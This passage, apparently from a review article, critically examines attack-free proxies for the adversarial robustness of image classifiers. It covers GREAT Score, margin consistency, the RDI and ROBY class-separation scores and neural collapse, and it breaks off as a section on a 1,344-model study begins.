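The competition has used problems of this kind since 2025. Kaulen and colleagues explain that every problem in that year's set had a planted counterexample. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, gave none and came second.

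Some errors come from rounding. Most verifiers analyze the network as if it used exact arithmetic, but the deployed network runs with limited precision, so an input very close to the boundary can change class from one machine to another. Ladner and colleagues therefore specified which software must be used to check counterexamples, but they acknowledge that this cannot settle borderline cases for every machine. In the longer term, they want to require verifiers to produce a proof for each certificate that a separate program could check.

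## Can the model's confidence replace an attack?

Estimating the slope of a model's output takes many gradient computations, and proving a limit on it takes even more work. A model's confidence, the probability it gives each class, comes from a single run. But the safe radius depends on the slope as well as the margin, as *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) also derives. Confidence can therefore substitute for distance only if the slopes are similar across the inputs or models being compared.

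### How GREAT Score works

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, proposed a confidence score that they described as a certified measure of robustness. It works as follows:

1. Choose a class at random, and have an image generator turn a list of random numbers z, drawn from a normal distribution, into a picture of that class.
2. Run the classifier on the picture.
3. Take the confidence in the right class and subtract the highest confidence in any wrong class. If the result is negative, use zero.
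4. Multiply by √(π/2), which is about 1.25.
5. Average the results over all the pictures. The main tests used 500.

For a picture G(z) of class c, with confidences f₁, f₂ and so on, the score before averaging is

g = √(π/2) · max( f_c − highest other f , 0 ).

If the classifier gives the right class a confidence of 0.7 and the runner-up 0.2, the picture's score is the difference, 0.5, multiplied by 1.25, or about 0.63. A misclassified picture scores zero, so the average of the two scores is about 0.31.

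The generated pictures are meant to represent all the images a classifier might meet, not just one test set. The theorem in *GREAT Score* states that, if every confidence lies between 0 and 1, the expected score is a certified lower bound on the average size, in the Euclidean norm, of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's decision on a generated picture. A score of 0.5 would mean that an attacker must change the pictures by at least 0.5 on average.

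### What the proof covers

The proof, in the appendix, uses a fact related to the one behind randomised smoothing. When any function with values between 0 and 1 is averaged over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, moving the centre of the noise changes the average by at most √(2/π), or about 0.80, per unit of distance.

In GREAT Score, the Gaussian noise is the generator's input, z. The fact therefore limits how much the average confidence gap can change when someone adds a shift δ to z, which produces the image G(z + δ). But the proof applies this limit to G(z) + δ, which adds the shift to the finished image. That step doesn't follow, so the guarantee covers changes to the generator's input but not an attacker's changes to the image.

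Even for the generator's input, the limit applies only when all the pictures share the same shift, but an attacker can choose a different change for each picture.

A small example shows that the theorem is false for images. Suppose each image is a single number, and the generator produces 0.51 for class A and 0.49 for class B, whatever z is. The classifier outputs A with full confidence above 0.5 and B with full confidence below it. Every image gets the highest possible score, 1.25, but a change of just over 0.01 changes the predicted class.

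The same problem affects real networks, because the theorem allows any method of turning logits into numbers between 0 and 1. The usual method is softmax, which exponentiates the logits and scales the results to add up to 1. If a developer first divides the logits by a constant close to zero, called the temperature, the top confidence moves towards 1 without changing any answer or moving the boundary. Every model's score then approaches 1.25 times its ordinary accuracy on the generated pictures, however close the boundary is.

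Li and colleagues checked the bound on 20 generated pictures with one adversarially trained network. For all 20 pictures, the change that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed was larger than the score. The test was easy to pass, because the attack's average distance for that network was 1.86 and the score cannot exceed 1.25.

### Ranking 17 CIFAR-10 models

Even without a guarantee, GREAT Score could still be useful for ranking models. Li and colleagues tested this on 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, with a Euclidean budget of 0.5. They computed confidences by applying a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), to each class separately. The Spearman correlation between GREAT Score and robust accuracy on RobustBench was 0.66.

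RobustBench uses real test images, so they also ran AutoAttack on the 500 generated images. The correlation was only 0.37, even though using the same images for the score and the attack should have made a close match easier. With 17 models, a correlation of that size could be due to chance. The published scores for generated images give slightly lower correlations, 0.62 and 0.32.

They then calibrated the score, which raised the correlations to 0.90 and 0.69. To do this, they ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on the generated pictures and recorded how much it had to change each one. They tried temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.00001 and kept the one whose scores ranked the models most like the size of those changes did. The best results therefore depend on an attack. They also come from the same 17 models used to choose the temperature, so they don't show how well the calibrated score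 would rank a new model.

How confidence was computed mattered even more than the temperature. The table gives Spearman correlations. The last row, calculated from the published figures, uses only the average attack distances.

| Measure | With RobustBench | With AutoAttack on generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, uncalibrated | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Sigmoid, calibrated | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Softmax, calibrated | −0.50 | −0.53 |
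| Softmax then sigmoid, calibrated | −0.25 | −0.27 |
| Sigmoid then softmax, calibrated | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Carlini–Wagner distance alone | 0.75 | 0.85 |

With softmax, the most common choice, models with higher scores tended to be less robust. The theorem applies equally to all four versions, so an evaluator could not have known from the theory which one to use. An evaluator who has already run the attack for calibration could simply rank the models by the attack's distances. On the generated pictures, that ranking agrees with AutoAttack better than any version of the score does.

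Ordinary accuracy also takes little compute to measure, so it is a useful comparison for the GREAT Score. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) lists it for nine of the 17 models. On these nine, its correlation with robust accuracy is 0.73, compared with 0.72 for the uncalibrated GREAT Score and 0.90 for the calibrated one. Nine models are too few to separate the first two, but there is no sign that the uncalibrated score adds anything to ordinary accuracy. A comparison of margin measures across 1,344 models, discussed later, is a much larger test.

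The ImageNet results cover only five models. Li and colleagues give the correlation with RobustBench as 0.8 in one place and 0.9 in another. Their published scores rank the models first, third, second, fifth and fourth, which gives

ρ = 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × 24) = 0.8.

GREAT Score's ranking of five ImageNet models has a correlation of 0.8 with RobustBench's, compared with 0.6 for AutoAttack on generated pictures. But five models in random order would reach 0.8 or more about 7 percent of the time. The comparison also mixes norms, since RobustBench tests ImageNet models in the maximum norm and GREAT Score is meant for the Euclidean norm. Ordinary accuracy, known for four of the five models, ranks those four in the same order as RobustBench, while GREAT Score swaps two neighbouring pairs.

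### Confident models with no defence

Li and colleagues left out models with zero robust accuracy, so they never tested whether the score can detect a model with no robustness. It would probably fail to do so. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust models from RobustBench with undefended models of the same architecture and found that the undefended models were generally more confident, even on unaltered images.

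Suppose an undefended classifier gets 95 percent of the pictures right, giving the right class 0.99 and the runner-up 0.005 each time. With softmax, its GREAT Score is

1.253 × 0.985 × 0.95 = 1.17.

This is twice the highest of the 17 robust models' uncalibrated scores, which range from 0.11 to 0.58. It is also higher than eight of their calibrated scores, which range from 0.91 to 1.22. A classifier that was always right and fully confident would score 1.25, higher than any of these models. But Weng and colleagues needed an average Euclidean change of only 0.20 to 0.25 to attack undefended CIFAR-10 networks successfully.

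The uncalibrated scores of the 17 models use a sigmoid, which might give an undefended model a lower score. But the sigmoid version depends on the overall level of the logits. If the top two logits are 2 and −2, the score is 0.95. Adding 5 to every logit lowers the score to 0.06, although every answer and every distance stays the same.

Architecture also affects confidence. Four of the CIFAR-10 models in the study by Grabinski and colleagues were much less confident than the rest. They used two unusual designs, one that normalises the network's internal features and one that combines several networks. Models of each design had low confidence both with and without adversarial training.

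Extreme confidence can also make attack results misleading. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) examines film-review classifiers whose confidence had been pushed very high or very low. Standard text attacks succeeded less often against them because the change disrupted the attacks' search. The models altered only by temperature can't have become more robust, because their answers were the same as before. A highly confident model could therefore look robust both on a confidence score and under the attack used to check it.

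### The case for GREAT Score

The main advantage of GREAT Score is speed. Li and colleagues report that it is 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack, although their published run times work out to about 450 to 1,800 times. On the slowest model, AutoAttack took about 8.5 hours for 500 pictures and GREAT Score took 17 seconds. These speedups are for the uncalibrated score. Calibration adds an attack with 200 gradient steps for every picture, which removes much of the speedup.

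GREAT Score also needs only the model's outputs, so it works on online services whose internals are secret. Li and colleagues scored six services that classify faces by gender, using generated faces to avoid needing photographs of real people. All six scored lower on faces with glasses than on faces without. They also ran Square Attack on one of the services, DeepFace, with 100 queries per picture. Its accuracy under attack was 65.8 percent with glasses and 89.0 percent without, and its GREAT Scores were 0.76 and 0.97.

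This agreement is some evidence that the score can identify a weak group of inputs within one model. But misclassified faces score zero, so a group on which the service makes more ordinary mistakes would also score lower. The scores are also hard to compare between tasks. The six services scored between 0.58 and 1.05 overall, while the highest uncalibrated score of any adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model was 0.58. Face services are unlikely to be that much more robust than models trained for robustness. They may be more confident because they choose between only two classes.

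Li and colleagues also argue that a proxy need not match AutoAttack exactly, because AutoAttack's own rankings change with the evaluator's choices. They ranked ImageNet models on 10,000 random images, repeated this 100 times, and compared each ranking with the one from all 50,000 images. The average correlation was 0.907. On CIFAR-10, the rankings at budgets of 0.3 and 0.7 had a correlation of 0.95. A proxy can't realistically be expected to exceed these correlations, but the uncalibrated score falls far below them.

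The choice of images made a larger difference. AutoAttack's ranking on the generated pictures correlated at only 0.73 with the RobustBench ranking. Part of the disagreement is noise, because 13 of the 17 models are within 6 points of one another on the generated pictures, and the margin of error for 500 pictures is about 3 points. Using a generator avoids the bias of a particular test set, but the generator may itself favour some models. All 17 had higher robust accuracy on generated pictures than on test images, by 5 to 14 points, and the top four on generated pictures came from two projects that had used synthetic images in training.

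Researchers have since extended the idea beyond image classifiers. In *GRE Score*, Li, Chen and Ho assess language models using synthetic text and a margin between refusal scores. *Retention Score* covers models that take both images and text.

### Margin consistency

Confidence works better for a narrower task, finding which inputs of a single model are the easiest to attack. Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if its logit margins put inputs in the same order as their minimal perturbations do. For any two inputs x₁ and x₂,

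d(x₁) ≤ d(x₂) exactly when m(x₁) ≤ m(x₂),

where m is the logit margin and d is the smallest change that alters the model's answer, whether or not that answer was right.

"Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free" proves that a threshold on the logit margin can separate vulnerable inputs from robust ones at every budget if and only if the margins rank inputs in the same order as their minimal perturbations. Suppose three images have minimal perturbations of 2/255, 6/255 and 12/255, and logit margins of 1, 3 and 7. At a budget of 8/255, the first two are vulnerable, and flagging every image with a margin of 3 or less catches both without flagging the third. If the second image had a margin of 9 instead, no threshold would work, because any threshold high enough to catch it would also flag the third.

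Real models have the property only to a degree, which Ngnawé and colleagues measured with Kendall's τ. They estimated the minimal perturbations of 10,000 test images with FAB, the AutoAttack component that looks for the nearest adversarial input, and set no limit on the size of the change. They tested 19 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models and 13 CIFAR-100 models in the maximum norm. The correlations were at least 0.68 for all but two models and reached 0.86. At a τ of 0.75, the margin orders about seven out of eight pairs of images correctly. The results were similar for ten CIFAR-10 models in the Euclidean norm (0.66 to 0.80) and five ImageNet models (0.63 to 0.78).

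The margin is accurate enough for screening. For those 30 CIFAR models, a threshold that catches 95 percent of the images vulnerable at 8/255 wrongly flags 12 to 33 percent of the robust ones. The margin takes almost no extra computation, so an operator could use it to choose which inputs to attack or verify more thoroughly.

But the right threshold differs greatly between models. To catch 95 percent of the vulnerable images, it has to be 11.04 for a network trained with Mądry's method and 1.20 for a later network with the same architecture. An image with a margin of 5 would count as vulnerable on the first network and robust on the second. The second network is also more robust, with 51 percent robust accuracy compared with 37 percent for the first. So margins that rank one model's inputs well may still be misleading when used to compare models, which is how GREAT Score uses confidence.

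Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the layers before the last one stretch distances by about the same factor everywhere, at least in directions towards the boundary. In support, they found that an image's distance from its closest adversarial input, measured in the network's internal features, correlates with both the minimal perturbation and the logit margin. Limiting the margin's slope is not enough to ensure margin consistency. If the slope is at most 10, an image 0.1 from the boundary could have a margin of 0.8 while another 0.2 away has a margin of 0.5, so the closer image would have the larger margin.

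### Estimating robust accuracy from 500 attacked images

Margin consistency also offers a way to estimate robust accuracy without attacking the whole test set. Ngnawé and colleagues proceed in three steps:

1. Attack a random sample of 500 test images to estimate their minimal perturbations.
2. Find the logit margin that best reproduces the sample's robust accuracy at the chosen budget when used as a threshold.
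3. Run the model on all the test images, and count those that it classifies correctly with a margin above the threshold.

The attack sets the threshold separately for each model, so differences in scale between models don't matter. If a model were perfectly margin-consistent, the threshold would lie between two neighbouring margins in the sample. Only about one test image in 500 falls between two such margins, so the error would be around 0.2 percentage points.

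Real models are less consistent, and the errors are larger. With samples of 300 images, the average error was below 2 percentage points for most models. An evaluator could instead attack 300 random images and report the share that the model still classifies correctly. At a robust accuracy of 50 percent, this simpler method has an average error of about 2.3 points, so an error just under 2 would be only a small improvement. The margin method is more useful for very large image collections, or for identifying which of the images that were not attacked are vulnerable. With both methods, errors in the attack's results carry over into the estimate.

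### When margin consistency fails

Two of the CIFAR-10 models had much weaker correlations, 0.28 and 0.43. A threshold that caught 95 percent of their vulnerable images also flagged about 83 percent of the robust ones, and the estimates of their robust accuracy were inaccurate. Both were trained with methods designed to increase the distance between the training images and the boundary, which may have weakened the link between distance and margin. But the first of these methods gave a correlation of 0.66 when used in the Euclidean norm, so the training method can't be the whole explanation.

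An evaluator can't tell from robust accuracy which models will fail. One of the two exceptions had 64 percent robust accuracy, among the highest in the study. The evaluator therefore has to attack a sample of images to find out whether the margin can be trusted on a particular model.

Ngnawé and colleagues partly repaired both models' scores by training a small extra network to predict minimal perturbations from the model's internal features. The correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.57 for one model and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other. But training the network required attack-based distances for 5,000 training images, and the repaired scores were still worse than the plain logit margins of the other models.

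The property may also disappear with very long training. If training continues well after a network has stopped making errors on its training images, the internal features of each class tend to collapse towards a single point. A complete collapse would give all images of a class the same logit margin, whatever their distance from the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues note that real networks do not collapse completely, and that the small remaining differences contain the useful information.

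The evidence for margin consistency comes from adversarially trained models. On an undefended model, an attack within the perturbation budget usually succeeds on every image, so there are no robust images to separate from vulnerable ones. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), which applies margin consistency to images of lung tumours, notes that minimal perturbations have little interpretive value in models without adversarial training.

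The threshold may also miss inputs that an attacker has already altered. It would flag the adversarial images that FAB produced, because their logit margins were very small. But FAB stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, and an attacker with budget left can continue until the model is confident in the wrong answer. When Grabinski and colleagues attacked undefended models with PGD, the models were on average more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Robust models did not show this reversal, but Ngnawé and colleagues left attacks designed to produce high margins for future work.

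## Can the geometry of internal representations replace an attack?

The layers of a classifier before the last one turn each image into a list of numbers, called its features. The last layer computes logits from these features to choose a class. If we treat each list as a point in space, the test images form one cluster per class in a good classifier.

Several proxies rest on the hypothesis that if each of these clusters is tight and far from the others, the images should lie far from the decision boundary and the network should be robust. An attacker has to move an image's features further to reach a distant cluster, but the perturbation budget limits changes to the pixels, and a network can turn a tiny change in pixels into a large movement of the features. The hypothesis therefore holds only if networks with well-separated clusters don't amplify small changes more than other networks do.

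### Two scores for class separation

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ROBY*, proposed a score that compares the spread of the classes with the distances between them. The spread of a class is the average distance of its feature points from their centre. For two classes i and j,

ROBYᵢⱼ = spreadᵢ + spreadⱼ − distance between the two centres.

A low value means the two classes are tightly clustered and far apart. If each has a spread of 1 and their centres are 8 apart, the value is 1 + 1 − 8 = −6. The network's score averages this value over all pairs of classes, and lower scores are meant to indicate more robust networks. This definition follows the paper's pseudocode. The formula in its text reverses the spread term, which would penalise tight classes.

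Before averaging, ROBY rescales the pair values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025) object in *RDI* that scores from different networks can't be compared, because each network's values are rescaled separately. Suppose one network has three pairs with values of −10, −8 and −4. These become 0, 0.33 and 1, and average 0.44. A second network with values of 0, 2 and 6 also averages 0.44 after rescaling, although its classes overlap much more.

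Song and colleagues' own score, the Robustness Difference Index (RDI), has no such step. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on the test images and record each image's features.
2. Group the images by the class that the network predicts, and find the centre of each group.
3. Measure the average distance of the images from their own group's centre, and average this over the groups. This is IntraD.
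4. Find the mean of all the centres, and measure the average distance of the centres from it. This is InterD.
5. Calculate RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD).

The result lies between −1 and 1, and higher scores are meant to indicate more robust networks. Suppose two images of class A have features (4, 1) and (4, −1), and two images of class B have features (−4, 1) and (−4, −1). The centres are (4, 0) and (−4, 0), each 4 from the midpoint, so InterD is 4. Every image is 1 from its own centre, so IntraD is 1, and RDI is (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. If the images were twice as far from their centres, RDI would fall to 0.5.

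Multiplying all the features by 100 leaves RDI unchanged, so larger numbers alone don't raise a network's score, unlike with a raw logit margin. Calculating RDI also requires no labels or gradients.

### Perfect rankings of undefended networks

Both scores did very well in their designers' own tests. Chen and colleagues trained ten architectures without defences on each of three datasets (CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing). They compared ROBY with PGD's success rate in the Euclidean and maximum norms, and Pearson's r ranged from 0.89 to 0.98. In all six comparisons, ROBY ranked the ten networks in the same order as the attack.

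Song and colleagues tested RDI on five image datasets and one set of spoken commands. They used six convolutional networks for the images and added a vision transformer for the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet. For images, they compared RDI with the average success rate of four attacks: PGD, RFGSM (a close relative of PGD), Carlini and Wagner's attack, and Square Attack. For speech, they used a single audio attack.

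The table gives Kendall's τ between each measure and accuracy under attack, calculated from Song and colleagues' published figures. The sign for ROBY is reversed so that a positive value always means the measure tends to give the same ranking as accuracy under attack.

| Dataset | Networks | RDI | ROBY | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 | 1.00 | −0.07 | −0.47 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 1.00 | −0.07 | −0.47 |
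| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.07 | −0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 7 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Speech commands | 5 | 1.00 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

RDI's ranking is perfect on every dataset, which is very unlikely to be luck, but the result comes from its designers and needs to be tested by someone else. ROBY's ranking was also perfect when its designers tested it, yet here it does no better than chance on the same three datasets. The two groups used different attack settings and trained their own networks.

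On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary accuracy ranks the networks as well as RDI, or nearly as well. One reason may be that Song and colleagues count every wrong answer on an attacked image as a success, even if the network already got the original image wrong. RDI adds more on the other datasets, where the most accurate networks were often among the easiest to attack.

RDI is also about 30 times faster than PGD, averaging 4.43 seconds per network compared with 133.39. ROBY took about as long as RDI on datasets with ten classes, but because ROBY compares every pair of classes, it took 220 seconds on Tiny-ImageNet, where RDI took 9.

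### The attacks behind those rankings were weak

A perfect match with an attack is only as informative as the attack. For CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps of 0.0025, with a budget of 0.1. Ten such steps can change a pixel by at most 0.025, a quarter of the budget. Song and colleagues do not state whether each run began at the original image or at a random point within the budget, but the attack is weak either way. If it began at the original image, its effective budget was 0.025, which is less than the usual 8/255 (0.031). If it began at a random point, it could still move each pixel by at most 0.025 from there.

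The results support the same conclusion. PGD left the six undefended CIFAR-10 networks with 9 to 27 percent accuracy. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, 30 steps of PGD with less than a third of the nominal budget left an undefended CIFAR-10 network with only 0.1 percent accuracy.

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, also succeeded more often than PGD on all 18 networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, it did so with only 200 queries per image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list better performance by a gradient-free attack than a gradient-based one as a warning sign.

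The attack on ROBY's CIFAR-10 networks is harder to judge because Chen and colleagues give a budget of 1.0 and a step of 2 without a unit. On a scale from 0 to 1, that budget would let an attacker replace the whole image, yet the maximum-norm attack failed on 61 percent of images for one network. The unit is therefore probably one colour level out of 255, which would make the budget an eighth of the usual one.

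A weak attack can still provide some information, because a network that withstands it more often may have a decision boundary slightly further from its images, and RDI may be tracking that distance. But a strong attack at the usual budget reduces the accuracy of undefended networks to almost zero, which leaves little to rank. The practical questions are whether the scores can distinguish defended networks from undefended ones and whether they can rank the defended ones.

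### Defended networks

Chen and colleagues also calculated ROBY for adversarially trained versions of their networks. The score improved for 29 of the 30 networks, as it should, but often by very little. For ResNet101 on CIFAR-10, for example, it fell from 0.2088 to 0.2061. Scores varied far more between architectures, ranging from 0.21 to 0.63 for undefended CIFAR-10 networks.

As a result, ROBY rates an undefended ResNet101 above nine of the ten adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. On each of the other two datasets, the best-scoring undefended network also outranks nine of the ten adversarially trained ones. A buyer who used ROBY to choose between suppliers could easily pick a network with no defence.

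Song and colleagues report that adversarial training raised RDI for almost all of their networks on the five image datasets. This supports using RDI to compare two versions of one network, but it does not show that RDI can compare different networks when only some of them have a defence.

Talluri tested a version of RDI on ten defended CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, using robust accuracy under AutoAttack as the reference. AutoAttack is a much better reference than the attacks in the original study. Talluri reports a Kendall's τ of 0.82, though the published scores give 0.87. Only three of the 45 pairs of models are in the wrong order, and the models in each of those pairs differ by no more than about half a percentage point in robust accuracy.

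This is the best result for a score based on class separation, but it comes from only ten models, with robust accuracies from 43 to 71 percent. Some reported details are also hard to believe. Talluri gives AutoAttack's running time as about 360 seconds per model, while Pan and colleagues needed more than 100 hours for each of the top two CIFAR-10 models.

Talluri also redefined InterD as the average distance between pairs of class centres, whereas the original is the average distance of the centres from their mean. In the example with four images, this raises InterD from 4 to 8 and the score from 0.75 to 0.88, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

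None of the ten models was undefended, and a rough calculation suggests that an undefended model could score higher than some of them. An undefended AlexNet had an RDI of 0.49 on CIFAR-10 in Song and colleagues' test. If the ten centres were evenly spread, the distance between two centres would be 1.49 times their distance from the middle, and Talluri's formula would give about 0.65 for the same features. That is higher than the scores of five of the ten robust models, and Talluri's scale would label the AlexNet "moderate". The comparison is approximate because Song and colleagues used vectors with one number per class, while Talluri used the layer before the logits, which can have hundreds of numbers.

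Talluri warns that RDI may not work for vision transformers or language models, because researchers had validated it only on convolutional networks. This is slightly too harsh, since Song and colleagues did test one vision transformer, though one model is very little evidence about vision transformers in general. That transformer had the highest RDI and the lowest attack success rate of the seven Tiny-ImageNet networks.

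### Identical features, different robustness

In *CÆNL*, Alqithami (2026) constructs pairs of small ReLU networks that have identical features on a set of images but very different robustness. This is a mathematical reason to doubt any score computed only from the features of unaltered images.

Each image in the construction is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. Class 1 contains (0.25, 0.4) and (0.25, 0.6), and class 2 contains (0.75, 0.4) and (0.75, 0.6). The first network maps class 1 to the features (0.98, −0.2) and (0.98, 0.2), and class 2 to (−0.98, −0.2) and (−0.98, 0.2). It predicts class 1 when the first feature is positive. The decision boundary lies halfway between the classes, so an attacker has to change the first number of an image by 0.25.

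The second network is the same except for a narrow spike in the first feature beside each image. Each spike is zero at the image itself, so all four images keep their features. But if an attacker moves the first number by 0.001, the spike pushes the first feature past zero and the answer changes. We can make the spikes as narrow as we like, so the nearest adversarial input can be arbitrarily close to the image.

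For both networks, InterD is 0.98 and IntraD is 0.2, so RDI is 0.80. The logits, confidence and ordinary accuracy are also identical. No score computed from these quantities can distinguish the two networks or guarantee a minimum level of robustness. Such a score leaves out the slope, which gets steeper as the spike narrows and which CLEVER is designed to estimate.

The proof allows for networks that nobody would train, and Alqithami points out that it does not identify what makes real networks fragile. A score could still work in practice if training that produced tight clusters also tended to produce gentle slopes, so we need evidence from trained networks.

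### Neural collapse

Ordinary training provides a test of the hypothesis. Very long training can undermine margin consistency by collapsing each class towards a single point. This is part of a broader pattern called neural collapse, in which the class centres also end up equally far from their mean, with equal and maximal angles between them. For C classes, the cosine of each angle is −1/(C − 1), so with ten classes every pair of centres is about 96 degrees apart. The last layer then assigns each input to the class with the nearest centre.

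Under complete collapse, IntraD is zero and RDI has its maximum value of 1. If tight, well-separated classes made a network robust, collapsed networks should be among the most robust. When researchers first described neural collapse in 2020, they suggested that it would help against adversarial attacks.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. They trained two kinds of convolutional network for 400 passes through the data, long enough for collapse to develop. They then attacked the training images using PGD with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255 each. This attack could cross the whole allowed region, unlike the one used to validate RDI on CIFAR-10.

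Attacks of this kind can reduce the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks to 0 percent. When Su and colleagues chose a target class for each image, the attacked image's features pointed in almost exactly the direction of the target class's centre, like those of a typical member of that class. The wide gap between class clusters did not prevent the attack, because a change to the image too small for people to notice moved its features across the gap.

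Su and colleagues report that adversarially trained networks also collapse. In these networks, unaltered and attacked training images form the same regular arrangement, but they are more spread out around their centres than in ordinary networks. Networks trained with TRADES collapsed much less while fitting the training data equally well. Judged only by how tightly the images cluster, an ordinary network would therefore look more robust than either kind of defended network.

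This appears to conflict with the RDI results, in which adversarial training usually made the classes more distinct. But neural collapse concerns training images after very long training, while RDI uses test images, whose clusters are looser. The direction of the effect may therefore depend on which images are used and how long the model is trained, which would be a serious weakness in a general-purpose score.

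Su and colleagues also built simple classifiers from the early layers of ordinary networks. Each classifier assigns an image to the class whose centre is nearest in that layer's features. These classifiers still got a significant share of the attacked images right, even though the full network did not. The attack targeted the full network, so one that targeted an early-layer classifier might fool that classifier too. Still, the result suggests that the perturbation's effect grows as it passes through the network. RDI uses clean features from the last layers, which don't show that growth.

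### Training for class separation

Neural collapse is a by-product of long training. A more direct test is to train networks for better class separation and then attack them. Alqithami did this on 100 ImageNet classes. The networks had no adversarial training, because the aim was higher accuracy from a limited number of labelled images.

The method adds a penalty when the spread within classes is too large compared with the spread between them. Both spreads are average squared distances, computed after scaling each image's feature vector to length 1. Alqithami trained six ResNet-50 networks without the penalty and six with a version whose strength adjusts automatically during training. The penalty lowered the ratio of within-class to between-class spread from about 4.0 to 1.6 and raised ordinary accuracy from 71.5 to 73.4 percent.

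The penalty did not improve robustness. Alqithami ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on 5,000 images for each network. The six networks without the penalty classified three attacked images correctly in total, and the six with it classified one. The full set of experiments covered twelve training methods and 72 networks, and no network classified more than one of its 5,000 attacked images correctly.

The results were all so close to zero that the test can't show whether the penalty moved the decision boundary slightly further away. The clusters were also far from complete collapse, since a ratio of 1.6 means the spread within classes was still larger than the spread between them. But a proxy that measured class separation would have shown a large improvement, even though robust accuracy at the standard budget did not improve.

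### Measuring the features under attack

If the features of clean images give too little information about robustness, researchers can attack the images and measure how far the features move. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, did this for 48 small networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. Three were undefended. The other 45 were adversarially trained with one of three attacks at one of five budgets, with three random seeds for each combination.

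All three attacks take a single step along the gradient, but they scale it differently. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the full ε. The Euclidean attack scales the gradient to a length of ε. The third, which the paper calls the ℓ∞ attack, scales the gradient so that only its largest entry reaches ε, and every other pixel changes by less. It stays within the same maximum-norm budget as FGSM but makes a much smaller overall change. At the second-largest budget, FGSM's changes had an average Euclidean length of 1.33, compared with 0.32 for the ℓ∞ attack.

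Ismalej and colleagues took the features just before the last layer, compressed them to three dimensions, and compared each image with its attacked copy in three ways:

- Displacement is the average distance between an image and its attacked copy, divided by the typical distance between two unaltered images.
- Neighbourhood recovery is the share of attacked copies that have their own original among the ten nearest unaltered images.
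- Distributional difference measures how far the whole cloud of attacked points differs from the cloud of unaltered ones.

Ismalej and colleagues conclude that accuracy and geometry can rank the same defences in opposite ways. When each defence faced the attack it had trained on, the ℓ∞-trained networks lost the least accuracy and so looked the most robust. But averaged over all three attacks, their features moved furthest and recovered the fewest neighbours at the three larger budgets. The FGSM-trained networks had the most stable features, and the Euclidean-trained networks were in between.

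Their own accuracy figures suggest a simpler explanation. The table gives accuracy, in percent, at the second-largest budget.

| Training | FGSM attack | Euclidean attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 29.6 | 43.0 | 76.6 |
| FGSM | 72.1 | 66.8 | 86.6 |
| Euclidean | 68.4 | 69.6 | 86.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 53.1 | 58.9 | 82.1 |

The matched comparison uses accuracies of 72.1 percent for FGSM training, 69.6 percent for Euclidean training and 82.1 percent for ℓ∞ training. The ℓ∞ figure is highest because the ℓ∞ attack is so weak that even undefended networks keep 76.6 percent accuracy against it. In each column, all the networks face the same attack, and the ℓ∞-trained ones always do worst of the three defences. Under FGSM, the ranking by accuracy matches the ranking by geometry, including at the next smaller and next larger attack budgets.

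Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that the matched attacks did not test the networks equally, and they treat this as a reason to report geometry as well. But an evaluator could avoid the problem by using the same attack on every network, as RobustBench does. The contradiction is therefore a good argument against matched-attack evaluation, but only weak evidence that geometry detects something accuracy misses.

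The size of the displacement is also a poor guide to how robust a network is. Under FGSM at the largest budget, displacement was 0.414 for the undefended networks, 0.300 for the ℓ∞-trained ones and 0.206 for the FGSM-trained ones, while accuracy fell by 85.6, 72.1 and 32.6 percentage points respectively. The ℓ∞ training therefore achieved 55 percent of FGSM training's reduction in displacement, but only 25 percent of its reduction in lost accuracy.

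Stronger attacks might change these rankings. The study ran no multi-step attack, and training with a single-step attack can produce networks that resist single-step attacks but not PGD. The study's networks were also tiny, and its largest budget, 32/255, is less than half the 0.3 that researchers commonly use for MNIST.

These measures need attacked images, so they are not attack-free proxies. If masked gradients make the attack fail, the features may hardly move, and the network will look stable as well as accurate. The measures were also slow to compute in this study. Compressing the features took 35 minutes and the statistical tests took 39, while training the networks took 26.

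## Which measures predict robustness across large sets of models?

GREAT Score's designers tested it on 17 CIFAR-10 models, and RDI's designers used five to seven networks per dataset. A high correlation over so few models may be luck, or it may hold only for networks trained in similar ways. Kim, Park and colleagues, in *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), ran a much larger test. They trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks and calculated 17 measures for each, varying eight training choices:

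- the architecture (three residual networks of different sizes)
- the training method (ordinary training, Mądry's adversarial training, TRADES, or a related method called MART)
- the number of attack steps used in training (one or ten)
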